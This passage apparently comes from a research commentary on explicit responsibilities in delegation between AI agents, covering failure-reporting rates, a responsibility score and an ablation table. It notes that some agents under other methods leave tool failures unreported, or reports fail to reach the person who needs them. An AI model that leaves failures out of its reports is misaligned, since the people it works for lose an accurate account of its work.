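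Nguyen and colleagues also measured what agents did when a tool or service returned a failure. With their mechanism, agents reported every failure and changed their actions after 99% of them. The changes solved or avoided the problem 67% of the time. Agents using the other methods reported between 74% and 96% of failures, so agents often report visible errors without an explicit commitment to do so. The missing rule therefore seems somewhat less dangerous for a vehicle that runs on a current language model. But the measure counts a failure as reported if any agent mentions it afterwards, even if the report doesn't reach the person who needs it.

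They combined these three measures with task completion into a responsibility score. Their mechanism scored 82.8, compared with 72.6 for AgentVerse. Across all the methods, higher responsibility scores went with higher task scores, partly because completion counts towards both.

The best evidence about explicit responsibilities comes from a further test on Claw-Eval with GPT-5.4, in which Nguyen and colleagues removed one part of the mechanism at a time.

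| Version of the mechanism | Task score | Responsibility score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.8 | 82.8 |
| Without explicit responsibilities for the trustee | 50.4 | 65.0 |
| Without explicit responsibilities for the trustor | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Without the states of a commitment | 56.6 | 47.8 |
| Without links between commitments | 60.8 | 68.9 |
| Without the message protocol | 46.7 | 69.3 |
| Task goes first to the most relevant agent only | 61.5 | 73.9 |
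| Task goes first to one random agent | 59.1 | 67.5 |

Removing the trustee's explicit responsibilities lowered the task score by 22.4 points, almost twice the loss from removing the trustor's. Scores varied by only one or two points between runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This is the most direct support so far for including the trustee's duties in a model of delegation between AI agents.

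The last two rows show that the mechanism's lead over other methods on this benchmark depends partly on which agents get the task first. In the complete version, every agent receives the task at the start. When only the most relevant agent received it first, the score fell to 61.5, below AgentVerse's 66.5, even though all the responsibilities were still explicit.

The test also does not show why the trustee's responsibilities matter. In this mechanism, an explicit responsibility both informs the agent of its duty and determines which actions the system allows. Removing it may therefore hurt performance because the agent has less information, fewer restrictions, or both. No version kept the duties and removed only the trustee's acceptance. Removing the message protocol also removes progress reports, questions and evidence of completion.

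Researchers could separate these explanations by giving every agent the same written duties and restrictions, and requiring only half of the agents to accept them before starting. If both halves did equally well, a good briefing would be enough when the terms are clear. Some tasks should include a duty the agent can't fulfil, such as reporting to an address that does not exist. Acceptance should help most in those tasks, because an agent that has to check its duties before agreeing can discover the problem while the trustor still has time to fix it.
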